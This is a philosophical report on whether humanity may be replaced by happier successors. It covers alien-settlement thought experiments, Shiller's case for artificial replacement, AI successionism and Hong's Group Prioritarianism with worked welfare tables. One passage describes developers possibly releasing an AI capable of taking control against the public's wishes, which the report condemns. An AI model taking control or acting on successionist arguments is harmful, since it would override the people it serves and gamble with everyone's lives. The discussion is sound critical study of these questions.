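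Peter Singer has argued that persons are not replaceable, though he thinks animals without self-awareness are. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, says that much of Singer's support for this comes from "the debit view of preferences". On this view, an unsatisfied preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. Creating a new person with satisfied preferences therefore can't make up for frustrating the preferences of someone you kill. McMahan argues that the debit view is untenable. For successors, the view has the awkward consequence that a planet of contented aliens is no better, as far as satisfying preferences goes, than an empty one.

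### Taking the fleet apart

The fleet example combines killing, coercion and replacement. The following four cases, invented for this report, separate them. In each, nobody foresees what happens, no other animal on Earth ever develops a civilisation, and nothing humans wrote remains legible.

- *Massacre*: In 2100, aliens painlessly kill every human overnight. They settle on Earth in 2220.
- *Sterilisation*: In 2100, aliens secretly make every human infertile. Nobody ever finds out why the births have stopped. The last human dies of old age in 2220, and the aliens settle.
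- *Disaster with settlers*: In 2100, a natural virus painlessly kills every human overnight. In 2220, aliens who didn't cause the disaster and couldn't have prevented it find the planet and settle.
- *Disaster without settlers*: The same virus kills every human, and nobody ever comes.

Wherever aliens settle, there are ten billion of them, and they live as well as humans would have.

| Case | Do humans die early? | Does anyone wrong them? | Who lives on Earth afterwards? |
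|---|---|---|---|
| Massacre | Yes | Yes | Ten billion aliens |
| Sterilisation | No | Yes | Ten billion aliens |
| Disaster with settlers | Yes | No | Ten billion aliens |
| Disaster without settlers | Yes | No | Nobody |

The aliens wrong people in both *Massacre* and *Sterilisation*, but only *Massacre* cuts lives short. If early death were the whole objection to the fleet, the sterilisation would be harmless. Most people would surely think it a terrible thing to do, which suggests that they also care about liberty and consent. Tännsjö's explanation of our reluctance to kill doesn't help much with *Sterilisation*, because the aliens use no physical force. The comparison is imperfect, since the sterilisation causes misery of its own. Couples long for children they can't have, and the last generation grows old with no one to look after it.

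In *Massacre* and *Disaster with settlers*, the same number of people die on the same night, and the same number of aliens live on Earth afterwards. The only difference is that in *Massacre* somebody kills the people. A strict welfarist has to call the two outcomes equally good, though she can still blame the murderers. Someone who believes in rights will see a serious wrong in the massacre and only a misfortune in the disaster. If people mind being replaced much less when nobody kills them, a large part of their objection was to the wrong of the killing.

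*Sterilisation and Disaster with settlers.* Moving from the first case to the second removes the wrongdoers but brings back the early deaths. Someone alive in 2100 might well prefer the sterilisation because she would live to be old, yet still think that it involves a wrong and the disaster doesn't. To remove only the wrongdoers, we would have to compare the sterilisation with a natural virus that makes everyone infertile.

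*Disaster with settlers* and *Disaster without settlers* are identical until 2220. The same people die with the same plans unfinished, and no one has violated their rights or ignored their wishes. The settlers can't read anything we left behind, so they don't finish anyone's work. If someone thinks one history is better than the other, the reason must be what happens on Earth after we are gone.

I expect most people would prefer the settlers to come. If so, they think it matters that value continues, even if humans aren't the ones who have it. An equivalence theorist would say neither history is better, because only the deaths are bad. Benatar, as a pro-extinctionist, would presumably prefer the empty planet. Some people might also dislike the thought of strangers in their cities, but no humans would be left to own the cities.

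The fleet case can't separate these views because the choice is between humans who keep their lives and aliens who kill them. Someone who thinks alien happiness is worthless will resist the fleet, and so will someone who thinks it matters as much as ours but believes in a right to life. The successors are also murderers in this case, and few people wish murderers well. In the two disasters, the successors have killed no one, so we can ask whether it matters that they exist without also judging a killing.

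But preferring the settlers doesn't commit anyone to species-neutrality. Humans are extinct in both disasters, so someone could think extinction was a terrible loss and see the settlers as a small consolation. We can test for that by bringing back the human crew from the altered fleet. The same virus kills everyone on Earth, but the settlers in 2220 are descendants of the humans taken from Earth 20,000 years ago. These ten billion people live as well as the aliens would have, and they can't read our books either.

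A species-neutral judge would see no difference in value between the human settlers and the alien ones. Someone who thinks the outcome with human settlers is better values human survival itself, or something that comes with it, such as kinship. She can't be objecting to murder or coercion, since nobody has done anything wrong.

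## A painless handover to happier minds

A handover is voluntary, unlike the case where a virus wipes out humanity and aliens later settle the Earth. People choose to be replaced and have no more human children. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity ought to do this once it can build the right successors.

### What Shiller assumes

Shiller thinks it reasonable to guess that artificial minds will equal or surpass human ones by the end of this century. People who worry about this mostly fear that such minds will be hard to control and might drive us extinct. Shiller finds this fear somewhat selfish.

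He makes two assumptions. The first is that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural minds in whatever morally relevant ways we like. They could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and see the beauty of a theorem. They could also be conscious, which he thinks may be the most controversial part of the assumption. He only sketches an argument for this. If neurons produce our behaviour, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, we could build creatures that act just as we do. We already infer that other animals have experiences from their behaviour and the processes behind it, so we would be under pressure to infer the same about these creatures.

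The other assumption is that it will be fairly easy to leave our faults out of our successors. Evolution shaped human beings to survive rather than to be happy, so our joints ache, we want things we can't have, we give in to temptations against our own interest, and we are cruel to one another. Shiller thinks these faults belong to our species and are not inherent in intelligence.

### From not harming to helping

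His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that if we can make future generations much better off while giving up comparatively little ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist. He needs the last clause because big policies affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born, as Adams said of the First World War. Someone born a century after a ban on coal would probably not have existed without it, so the ban can't have made her life better than it would otherwise have been.

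Shiller argues for this premise from a more popular one, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. This is the principle that we should not make ourselves better off by imposing burdens on future generations that far outweigh our gains, even if doing so changes who will exist. For example, continuing to burn coal for profit seems wrong even though the people who suffer from it may owe their existence to our decision.

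He then asks what could justify accepting this principle and rejecting the other. Perhaps polluters do something to future people, while people who decline to build a paradise only allow future people to go without one. Shiller doubts this difference matters in itself. He suspects it seems to matter because people who do harm often intend it, but neither principle involves intentions.

The view that we must not lower anyone's well-being, but needn't raise it, fails if our choice determines who exists. In that case we don't raise or lower any particular person's well-being, but only settle whether a better-off or worse-off group comes into existence. A rule against lowering well-being then becomes a rule against choosing the worse-off group, and anyone who obeys it chooses the better-off one.

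Shiller adds that nearly every policy with large effects on the far future will do both good and harm. If only the harm counted, morality would forbid almost all of them, so the good must count too. But this shows less than he needs, because a benefit can make a harm acceptable without anyone having a duty to provide the benefit. For example, a town may reasonably put up with a year of noise to build a swimming pool, but it would do nothing wrong by never building one.

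### The Artificial Replacement Thesis

Savulescu, the bioethicist who criticised Williams, has defended a principle of procreative beneficence, which says that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. He was writing about medical choices in ordinary reproduction, but Shiller extends the principle to artificial children and thinks it irrelevant what a child consists of or whose body it came from. Shiller still wants his own principle because it covers all later generations, and if a utopia would last, its advantages would keep accumulating.

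The idea that manufactured minds could be our children is easier to accept for a family than for a planet. Adoption shows that a child needn't be biologically related to its parents, but an adopted child is theirs because they bring it up. A factory that produces ten billion contented minds has not given anyone a child, because nobody has brought those minds up.

Shiller's conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design creatures who live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction so that those resources go to them. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all the other animals too, since wild animals suffer so much.

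Shiller sets limits that make this less alarming. Nobody may force the change on people now alive, and nobody has to kill themselves. One generation could have only artificial children, or each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. If every couple had a single child, eight billion people would dwindle to almost nobody in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. The last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. Shiller also leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and allows that people may have a right to natural children. He claims only that replacing ourselves is the "good and decent thing" for our species to do.

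Because of these limits, the objections to Alexander's alien fleet don't apply. But the limits also make it harder to say who should do what, because a species doesn't make decisions. If a tenth of humanity exercises its right to have human children, and those children do the same, humanity won't go extinct, and Shiller can tell them only that they could have been more decent. The Future Beneficence Principle also requires the sacrifice to be small, and it is unclear that it is. For a couple who long for a baby, the size of the sacrifice depends largely on whether an artificial one would satisfy them.

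### Three objections

Shiller considers the objection that our imperfections make our lives better. Someone who never struggles or fails might be happy, but her life could lack depth. He agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but doubts that we happen to have exactly the right ones. Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some imperfections are good for us, we could give our successors only those. For example, they could have limited lifespans or struggle to find love, if that would make their lives better.

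Playing chess well is an achievement even though people invented the game's difficulties, so a difficulty need not count for less because somebody put it there on purpose. The successors also would not have chosen their limitations, any more than we chose ours.

Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Medicine may cure our diseases, and genetic changes might make us calmer and kinder. Shiller expects it to be easier to create new beings from scratch, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and our characters depend on genes and upbringing in complicated ways. He also thinks we are making faster progress towards artificial intelligence than towards removing our own faults. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and he expects artificial creatures to need less of both.

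These are forecasts, so the reply could turn out to be false even if the ethics stayed the same. If humans became as easy to make happy as their successors, Shiller would have to rely entirely on the successors needing fewer resources, which would be a strange reason for a contented human population to die out.

The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. We protect gorillas and giant pandas without believing their lives are as good as ours, so perhaps our successors' world would be better with us in it. Shiller replies that designers could produce far more variety than exists among humans, who share most of their goals and interests. Even if only natural diversity counts, he argues, humans have damaged it, and a large artificial population could live on part of the Earth and let the rest go wild. He also doubts that it would be fair to create people with worse lives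 for the sake of variety. Someone may value the presence of disabled people without thinking it permissible to disable anybody.

### A token population

Shiller also answers the objection from diversity by suggesting that we could keep a few humans. He thinks any value in preserving a species is unlikely to depend on keeping more than a token number of its members. Small human communities could carry on while nearly all our resources went to artificial creatures.

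This doesn't fit well with the previous reply. If it is unfair to give people worse lives for the sake of variety, it is also unfair to keep producing humans for the reserve. Shiller could answer that humans there would have children because they wanted to. But then the reserve would exist because of their wishes rather than for diversity. If a billion people wished to live that way, it is hard to see why a token number should be enough.

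The offer also changes the thesis, since humanity would not be extinct. Anyone who only wants *Homo sapiens* to continue ought to accept it. I suspect many people would refuse, which would mean they want more than survival. People can be glad that pandas survive in reserves without wanting to live that way themselves. They may want humans to run their own affairs, or to be numerous enough to keep up orchestras and particle physics.

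Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a similar compromise on a larger scale. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), digital minds with an enormous capacity for well-being would get 99.99% of all resources and humans would get 0.01%. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium, but its size depends on the total being divided. Humans would get an area about as large as Northern Ireland if the total were the Earth's land, and at least ten million stars if it were all the stars in our galaxy.

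A better objection, from AI Frontiers, is that the offer holds only while both sides can have what they want. If utilitarians had to choose between humans and blissful machines, they would almost certainly choose the machines. That seems true of anyone who cares only about total well-being. Such a person gives humans a reserve because it takes few resources or makes the plan more popular, and might withdraw it if either changed.

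### Shiller's three exits

Shiller expects scepticism and says that people may read his argument as a reductio, which discredits its assumptions by showing what follows from them. Those who do have to say which assumption is false, and he suggests three candidates.

They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. Shiller finds this very reasonable, especially the claim about knowledge. But denying this doesn't answer the moral question. Someone appalled by the conclusion should not want her case to depend on a gap in the science of consciousness, because scientists may close it.

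They could instead say that something about us is irreplaceable. Naturalness is an obvious candidate, since nothing we design could be the product of undirected natural forces. Shiller thinks it would be ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. Cohen's conservatism seems a less arbitrary version of this reply, since it doesn't require humanity to have some quality that its successors must lack.

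Or they could hold that we owe very little to future generations, which Shiller describes as an extreme view with few adherents. But they don't have to go that far. Perhaps burning coal for profit is wrong because it floods people's homes and ruins their harvests, and everyone should have at least a decent life. Someone who believes this accepts a demanding duty to the future, but not a duty to replace decent lives with ecstatic ones. Shiller calls human lives "quite suboptimal", but a life can be far from the best possible and still be good.

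### Who wants a handover now?

Tännsjö, who hopes that blissful robots will take our place, resembles Shiller in caring about how well the successors' lives go.

Other people welcome artificial successors for reasons that have little to do with happiness. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think it is wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values, even if humans may go extinct as a result. Samuel wants a new humanism to oppose them. Unlike the successionists, Shiller wants humans to choose their successors' characters with great care.

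According to AI Frontiers, the computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that human extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back. Shiller could agree with that. But Sutton has also said that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it. Even if it is inevitable, that gives us no reason to welcome it or hurry it along, just as the inevitability of death gives people no reason to stop going to the doctor.

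An AI Frontiers essay argues that utilitarians are more dangerous than "accelerationists", its term for people who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use. It cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines to be morally better than us, and another one in twenty because they expect machines to be better at surviving. These are one person's estimates, and people who are comfortable with an idea in conversation may never act on it. The essay also lists senior staff at AI companies who have ties to effective altruism, a movement it describes as close to utilitarianism. Such ties are weak evidence of their views on extinction, and the essay admits that perhaps none of them would endorse it.

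Its best argument doesn't require them to. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in charge of AI, but a few developers think this will prevent an immense amount of future happiness. They might release an AI capable of taking control, hoping that humans would survive. This would gamble with everyone's life against the majority's wishes, so it would not be a handover in Shiller's sense, and his supporters should condemn it too. But the more happiness they believe is at stake, the more tempted they may be to act without people's consent.

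Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label obscures a larger group of people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism as Samuel defines it but still want posthumans to replace our species. They want these posthumans to be transformed versions of us, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers. This takes the objection that humans could be perfected to the point where no humans remain. Even if everyone went along with it, our species would still be replaced, though in a way that some critics of machine successors might accept.

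It can be hard to tell which of these futures someone has in mind. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who says he quarrelled with Larry Page over this subject, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many people took him to mean that digital beings should replace us. But a bootloader normally stays on the disk after the computer has started, so his words also fit a future in which humans survive.

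Some opponents would accept successors as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They consider a successor only for the case where a threat such as an incurable virus brings us close to extinction. Others object to losing control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule us permanently, and calls this much better than everyone dying. Losing control is different from being replaced, because humans could live on forever under such a ruler, and in Shiller's handover they could stay in charge until the last of them dies.

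*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because people find the risks of AI painful to think about and are relieved to hear that replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well be true of some successionists, but it is no objection to Shiller's argument, and the belief that nothing could ever replace us is comforting too.

### Other people will replace us anyway

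Nearly everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years, and others will have replaced them. A utilitarian might say that we can therefore choose only who replaces us. Someone who minds artificial successors much more than human ones seems to care about the species itself, not just the people in it. We could call this attitude species preservationism.

Suppose a cure for ageing is ready, but delaying it by a century would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Billions of people would die because they didn't get the cure. With eight billion people alive, that reduction in risk would save 80 million lives on average, so the delay would do far more harm than good if only those people counted. Preservationists might accept it, but so might people who care about the happiness of future generations, if they assume that nobody would come after us. To tell the two groups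 apart, we have to add that equally happy successors would take over if humans died out. Anyone who would still accept the delay is probably a preservationist.

The utilitarian will call this speciesism, and ask why anyone should care about a category instead of the individuals in it. But people often care about groups that outlast their members. Every player in a village cricket club eventually retires, yet the village could still lose something if the club closed and a better team from elsewhere took over the ground. New players join the club while the old ones are still there and learn from them, and human generations overlap in the same way.

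This reply works, but it doesn't give a reason to preserve *Homo sapiens* in particular. The club could recruit from abroad, one player at a time, until none of its players came from local families, and it would still be the same club. Artificial children who grew up in human homes and went to human schools might join humanity in the same way, but happy minds that arrived ready-made would not.

*Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar distinction. It accepts very gradual change, as in our evolution from apes, provided that each generation produces and endorses the next. It contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The sterilisation makes this an unfair test, but even if the chimpanzees had simply stopped breeding, many people would see a difference between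 llamas succeeding them and their own descendants doing so.

The difference isn't biological, because the llamas are as biological as the chimpanzees. The essay even leaves room for uploading a family to a computer and running its future evolution at enormous speed, as long as the simulation is faithful and every generation in it lives a full life. It gives a more tentative yes to a person editing her own genes, step by step, until she turns into her own remote descendant, if she could reflect on each step.

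### Would you swap your family?

The essay argues mainly by analogy with the family. Few of us would have our relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. We prefer our relatives because they are ours, and we may prefer humanity for the same reason.

But killing and sterilising people is wrong even when they aren't our relatives. In Shiller's handover nobody loses a relative, and the humans who are replaced are children not yet conceived. A closer comparison would be an elderly, childless couple deciding whether to leave their farm to a distant cousin they have never met or to a family of strangers who would be happier there. Many people would choose the cousin, but hardly anyone would call the couple heartless for choosing the strangers. Loving our family gives us a strong reason not to give up the people in it, but a much weaker reason to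 make sure the family line continues.

The analogy also supports a claim about attachment, not one about value. You and a stranger can each be right to save your own brother, but you can't both be right that the world is better if your own brother is the one who lives. The same is true of the humans and the otters. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that it would be weird to expect other people to prefer her family to their own.

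We can easily miss our partiality toward our own species, because everyone in the conversation is human. Since we would all grieve for humanity, our grief can look like the recognition of an impartial fact. If artificial minds joined the conversation, they might be attached to their own kind in the same way.

People who oppose a handover may still prefer to rely on attachment. A commenter on the forum post *Alignment and Succession* claims that anyone who says what determines value must accept that replacing humans might be best. That isn't quite true, since one could count human survival itself among the things that determine value, but the family analogy gives us no reason to do so.

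Attachment is still a problem for Shiller, who says the good and decent thing is to step aside. We don't think a mother is more decent for being willing to give up her child for a nicer one. And his principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little, so if most people would be heartbroken at the end of humanity, he has to count their grief as a loss. He could reply that endless generations of happiness outweigh a few generations of grief. He also compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own race or sex, and few people would give much weight to a racist's grief at having neighbours of another race. So Shiller's case depends on whether love of humanity is more like love of a family or more like racism, the question Pugh and colleagues tried to answer by appealing to a shared history.

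*Why I am not a successionist* says that the preference for our own kind is hardwired in us. One commenter replies that he also has a hardwired wish to hurt his opponents, which he works hard to suppress. He is right that biology alone can't justify the preference, and that we have to ask whether we endorse it on reflection. Most parents endorse their love for their children, but people who think hard about love for their species disagree about whether to endorse it. The same commenter would want to meet any successors first, to see whether they brought him the kind of joy he feels watching a child play. If they did, attachment would give him a reason to want them to flourish too.

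An essay in AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, a general theory of attachment on which we should weight each being's well-being by how closely we are connected to that being. This explains why parents may put their children first. According to the essay, humans who followed Eigenism could also be considerate towards AIs without letting AIs replace them. But the weights are different for everyone, so Eigenism can't be used to rank outcomes impartially. An AI that followed it might put other AIs first, which is awkward because the essay recommends that AIs adopt something closer to commonsense morality and presents Eigenism as a formal version of it. A possible reply is that AIs would be closely connected to the humans who made them. But if connection runs both ways, humans would then have more reason to make room for AIs.

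## Do all welfare-based theories favour the happier minds?

Attachment to humanity doesn't show that a world with humans in it is better. A welfarist who wants to show this has to argue from how well off everyone is, which looks hopeless if the successors are happier than we are and need fewer resources. In *Group prioritarianism* (2024), the philosopher Frank Hong tries to give such an argument. He thinks there may be good reasons against replacement that have nothing to do with welfare, but he doesn't want to leave the defence of humanity to people who accept them. He thinks welfarists could themselves threaten our survival if they came to believe that replacing us was obligatory.

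### The utility monster

In 1974 Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a creature that turns resources into welfare so efficiently that total welfare is greatest when it gets everything and humanity gets nothing. Nozick thought the mere possibility of such a creature was an embarrassment to utilitarians.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds might really be like this. They could be cheap to produce, and might experience hundreds of years in a short time by the clock, or feel pleasures that human brains can't. Hong notes that not everyone thinks more experienced time means more welfare, and that it is an open question whether machines can have any welfare. He sets these doubts aside because he wants to know whether human survival can be justified in the hardest case.

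Hong assumes that sacrificing humanity to the monster would be wrong. Most people would agree, but they are probably picturing people who starve so that the monster can eat. In Shiller's handover nobody starves, and the humans who miss out are never born. Someone could therefore object to the sacrifice but not to a handover, so Hong needs a separate reason to create humans instead of successors.

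### Sharing a thousand units

Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources. A human uses 10 units over a lifetime and has a welfare of 50. A successor uses 1 unit and has a welfare of 80. We could give everything to humans, give everything to successors, or set aside 1% for a single human and give the rest to successors, as a very small version of Shiller's token population.

| Outcome | Lives | Total welfare | Average welfare | Sum of square roots |
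|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 707 |
| All successor | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80 | 8,944 |
| One human, 990 successors | 991 | 79,250 | 79.97 | 8,862 |

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. The single human enjoys 50 units, but the ten successors who could have lived on her resources would have enjoyed 800 between them. The average view also favours the successors, because the human brings the average down slightly.

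Prioritarians think that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) explains in *Egalitarianism Is False* that, on this view, it is better to give five extra units of welfare to someone badly off than to someone well off. One way to represent this is to take the square root of each person's welfare before adding. A human then contributes about 7.1 and a successor about 8.9. This shrinks the successor's advantage, but ten successors can live on what one human uses, and together they contribute about 89.

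Hong shows that stranger theories give the same result. If welfare above the human level counts for nothing, each successor counts as 50, and a thousand of them still outweigh a hundred humans. Other utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of every life, so that lives below that level make the world worse. In our example, the all-human outcome is better than the all-successor one only if the critical level is above 83. But at that level every life in both outcomes counts as a loss, so an empty planet would be better than either.

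Of these theories, only the average view favours the successors solely because they are happier. If each successor had a welfare of only 20, their total welfare would be 20,000, and the sum of square roots would be 4,472. The total and prioritarian views would still favour replacing humans with these minds, which would be less than half as happy, while the average view would favour keeping humans. If instead each successor had a welfare of 80 but needed 500 units, only two could live, and only the average view would prefer them to a hundred humans.

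Prioritarians can even favour replacement when it lowers total welfare. If each successor had a welfare of 1, their total would be 1,000, a fifth of the human total. But the sum of the square roots of their welfare would also be 1,000, compared with 707 for the humans. Francis (2022) argues that prioritarianism doesn't directly imply that less welfare spread over more people can be better, but that prioritarians are implicitly committed to further principles which, combined with prioritarianism, do imply it.

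Hong calls the general version of the problem Beneficent Replacement. On this principle, the world always gets better when ten successors, each with a hundred times a happy human's welfare, take that human's place. If we start with a hundred humans and replace them one at a time, and every step is an improvement, the final world of a thousand successors is better than the original world and every mixture in between. Anyone who thinks the best world contains some humans has to deny that every step is an improvement.

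### Equality and people who never exist

Egalitarianism gives no reason to favour the humans. Everyone in the all-successor world has a welfare of 80, and the all-human world is also equal, at a lower level. The only unequal outcome is the one where a single human lives among 990 happier successors, so an egalitarian has a reason against keeping her. Egalitarians could object to successors living in luxury beside poor humans, but that objection doesn't apply once there are no humans.

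Equality may also apply between people who exist and people who could have existed instead. Harvard's *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off* (2026) announces an article by the philosopher David O'Brien on comparisons of this kind. But such comparisons would also count against the humans, because humans with a welfare of 50 would be worse off than the successors who could have replaced them, while the successors would be better off than the humans they replaced.

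Hong finds one kind of existing theory that can resist Beneficent Replacement. On strong person-affecting views, an outcome is better or worse than another only if someone is better or worse off in it. Hong assumes that no one can be better or worse off than if they had never existed. On these views, replacing future humans with successors therefore makes the world neither better nor worse.

The two worlds can't be equally good either. If they were, making one successor happier would make the successor world better than the human world, even though nobody would be better off in it than in the human world. So Hong concludes that strong person-affecting views have to treat the worlds as incomparable. This blocks an argument for replacing humans, but provides no welfarist reason to keep them.

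### Adding up groups

Hong's solution, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. He supports it with three cases. In the first, two equally qualified and equally well-off people want the same job, and it may seem better to hire the one from a historically marginalised group. In the second, two groups are now equally well off, but one used to oppress the other, and it may seem better to transfer some welfare to the group that had less in the past. In the third, we can either save the last hundred polar bears, who would have 5 units of welfare each per year, or build a mall that gives a thousand humans 1 extra unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many people would save the bears.

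The polar bears are the closest case to human extinction, but they may not support a theory about welfare. People also protect rare orchids, which have no welfare at all. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (2025) distinguishes between supporting a species' survival and promoting the total welfare of its members. Someone who wants to save the polar bears may care only about the first, whereas Hong's formula counts only the second:

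O(X) = g(w_s(x_s)) + g(w_h(x_h))

Here x_s and x_h are the shares of resources that go to the successors and the humans, and the functions w_s and w_h convert those shares into each group's total welfare. The function g is increasing and concave, so it rises more and more slowly as its input grows. O(X) is the value of the whole outcome.

If g is the square root, an ordinary prioritarian takes the root of each individual's welfare and then adds the results, whereas Hong adds up the welfare within each group and then takes the root of each total. A thousandth successor therefore raises the root only slightly, because the group already has almost 80,000 units, while the first human raises her group's total from zero.

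In our example, the all-successor outcome is worth √80,000, or about 282.8. Keeping one human and 990 successors is worth √50 + √79,200, or about 288.5, so the reserve is now an improvement. The best outcome has six humans and 940 successors and is worth about 291.5.

With the square root, each group should get resources in proportion to the welfare it gets from each unit of resources. A human gets 5 units of welfare and a successor 80, so humans should receive about 6% of the resources. In Hong's own example, successors are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and humans receive about 0.1%. If successors were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would receive about 0.01%, the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. Hong finds this match striking, but a different function or efficiency would have given a different share.

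Hong doesn't claim that the square root is the right function, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Function g | Humans | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 6 | 940 |
| Cube root | 20 | 800 |
| Logarithm | 50 | 500 |

If we use the logarithm of each group's total, humans get half of the resources however efficient the successors are. But the logarithm falls without limit as a group's total approaches zero, so no amount of happiness among the successors could make up for the absence of humans. Most defenders of humanity would not go that far.

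### Which groups count?

The number of groups matters as much as the function. Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and something like total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to the same group. Both favour the successors, so the theory favours human survival only if the groups are somewhere between these extremes.

Even sensible ways of drawing group boundaries can change the answer. If we use the square root and count ten human nations as separate groups but the successors as one, the best outcome has forty humans instead of six. If we instead count ten kinds of successor as separate groups and the humans as one, the best outcome has one human.

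Hong suggests that a feature probably marks out a relevant group if it helps to explain a vast difference in welfare. Race and gender can do this in an unjust society, and so can the difference between humans and successors. He thinks a group can be relevant in other ways too. Cantonese speakers in China may deserve schools and news in their own language even if they are as well off as everyone else, and humans might deserve something similar among machines no happier than they are.

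But this suggestion could apply to groups other than species. Some people are born cheerful and others prone to depression, and the difference can affect their whole lives. If people prone to depression are a relevant group, the human share has to be divided again. And if species are the relevant groups, there are far more than two. Beetles alone have hundreds of thousands of species, and if beetles feel anything, each species would have its own claim.

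Hong accepts that he has no complete theory of which groups matter. He compares his approach with David Lewis's theory of statements such as "if the match had been struck, it would have lit". According to Lewis, this statement is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which someone strikes it. We find out which similarities matter partly by considering which such statements are true. Similarly, Hong thinks we find out which groups matter by considering who should get resources. The group of people exactly as well off as Bob isn't relevant, because favouring them would be absurd.

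We then count humanity as a relevant group because we already think it should have a share, so the theory can't do much to persuade anyone who doubts that humans should get resources. *Group Prioritarianism* (FSH 2023), a draft that Hong posted under those initials, is more pessimistic about this problem than the published paper. Hong suspected that any set of principles for choosing groups would let in some group that doesn't matter, but thought the theory could do without such principles.

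### Making new groups

If groups matter, creating more of them could apparently improve the world. Hong imagines a population with a total welfare of 1,000, in which people begin to oppress the bald a little. If bald and non-bald people then form separate groups, each with a total of about 500, the square-root value rises from about 32 to about 45, even though oppression doesn't make the world better by dividing people.

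To avoid this, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations containing different groups are incomparable. Creating a group by oppression then doesn't improve the world, but he admits that it doesn't make the world worse either. He also considers a weaker principle, on which the effect on existing groups is only one of several things that matter. This would let us condemn the oppression, but the successors' enormous total welfare might then outweigh the loss of humanity.

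The strong principle also makes a world with only humans incomparable with a world with both humans and successors. Hong welcomes this, because it means we have no reason to create successors. But it also means we have no reason not to, and the theory becomes much more demanding once one exists. If one successor lives among 99 humans, then on the square-root version it would be best for the human population to shrink to six in later generations so that 940 successors could live. Anyone who wants a large human population would therefore have to stop the first successor from being built, which Hong's theory gives them no reason to do.

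He doesn't think that successors could take everything by dividing themselves into ever more groups, because we would have to treat each group in a completely different way socially. He seems to dismiss this possibility too quickly. Engineers who can design minds could presumably give them different languages, customs and capacities for happiness, and the resulting societies might differ more than human nations do.

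FSH defends the principle with a case about animals. If we use up resources for our own benefit, a new species of insect will evolve, whereas if we conserve them, a new species of bird will evolve. The birds would have better lives, but the insects' lives would also be worth living. According to FSH, we have no reason to make a sacrifice so that the birds will exist instead. That may be reasonable for insects and birds, but suppose engineers can build either joyful successors or anxious ones whose lives are barely worth living. If these would be different groups, the outcomes are incomparable, so the engineers have no reason of this kind to choose the joyful ones. Someone worried about replacement should still want to say that the engineers do have such a reason.

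### Past humans and miserable masses

Parfit objected that, on the average view, we might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. If the Egyptians were extraordinarily happy, adding good lives today could lower the average and so, on this view, make the world worse. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, theories face objections like this insofar as they are non-separable, meaning that the value of adding lives can depend on other lives the addition doesn't affect.

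Hong accepts that his theory is sensitive to history. If ancient Egyptians had a golden age, it might be better today to give a chocolate bar to a non-Egyptian than to an Egyptian. He thinks this sensitivity is an advantage, because it explains why a group may be owed reparations even after its members have caught up.

But if past welfare counts, the case for adding more humans is weaker, because many have already lived. Suppose eight humans, with a combined welfare of 400, lived before we divide our 1,000 units. On the square-root version, giving everything to successors is worth √400 + √80,000, or about 302.8. Keeping one more human is worth √450 + √79,200, or about 302.6, so it would be better to stop at eight. Hong's calculation of humanity's share leaves out past welfare. That omission may not matter if the successors will fill a galaxy, because their total welfare would be far greater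 than all the welfare humans have ever had. In a shorter or smaller future, however, the theory could favour replacing us because so many humans have already lived.

Hong thinks another case is much more worrying. The Few are a handful of royals with wonderful lives, and the Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more member of the Few whose life is just okay. If the Masses are numerous enough to have the larger total, and g is concave enough, it is better to create the extra royal. This problem arises with functions that level off more sharply than the square root or the logarithm, such as one with an upper limit. With the square root or the logarithm, doubling the Masses' welfare adds more than creating one person who is worse off than the existing royals.

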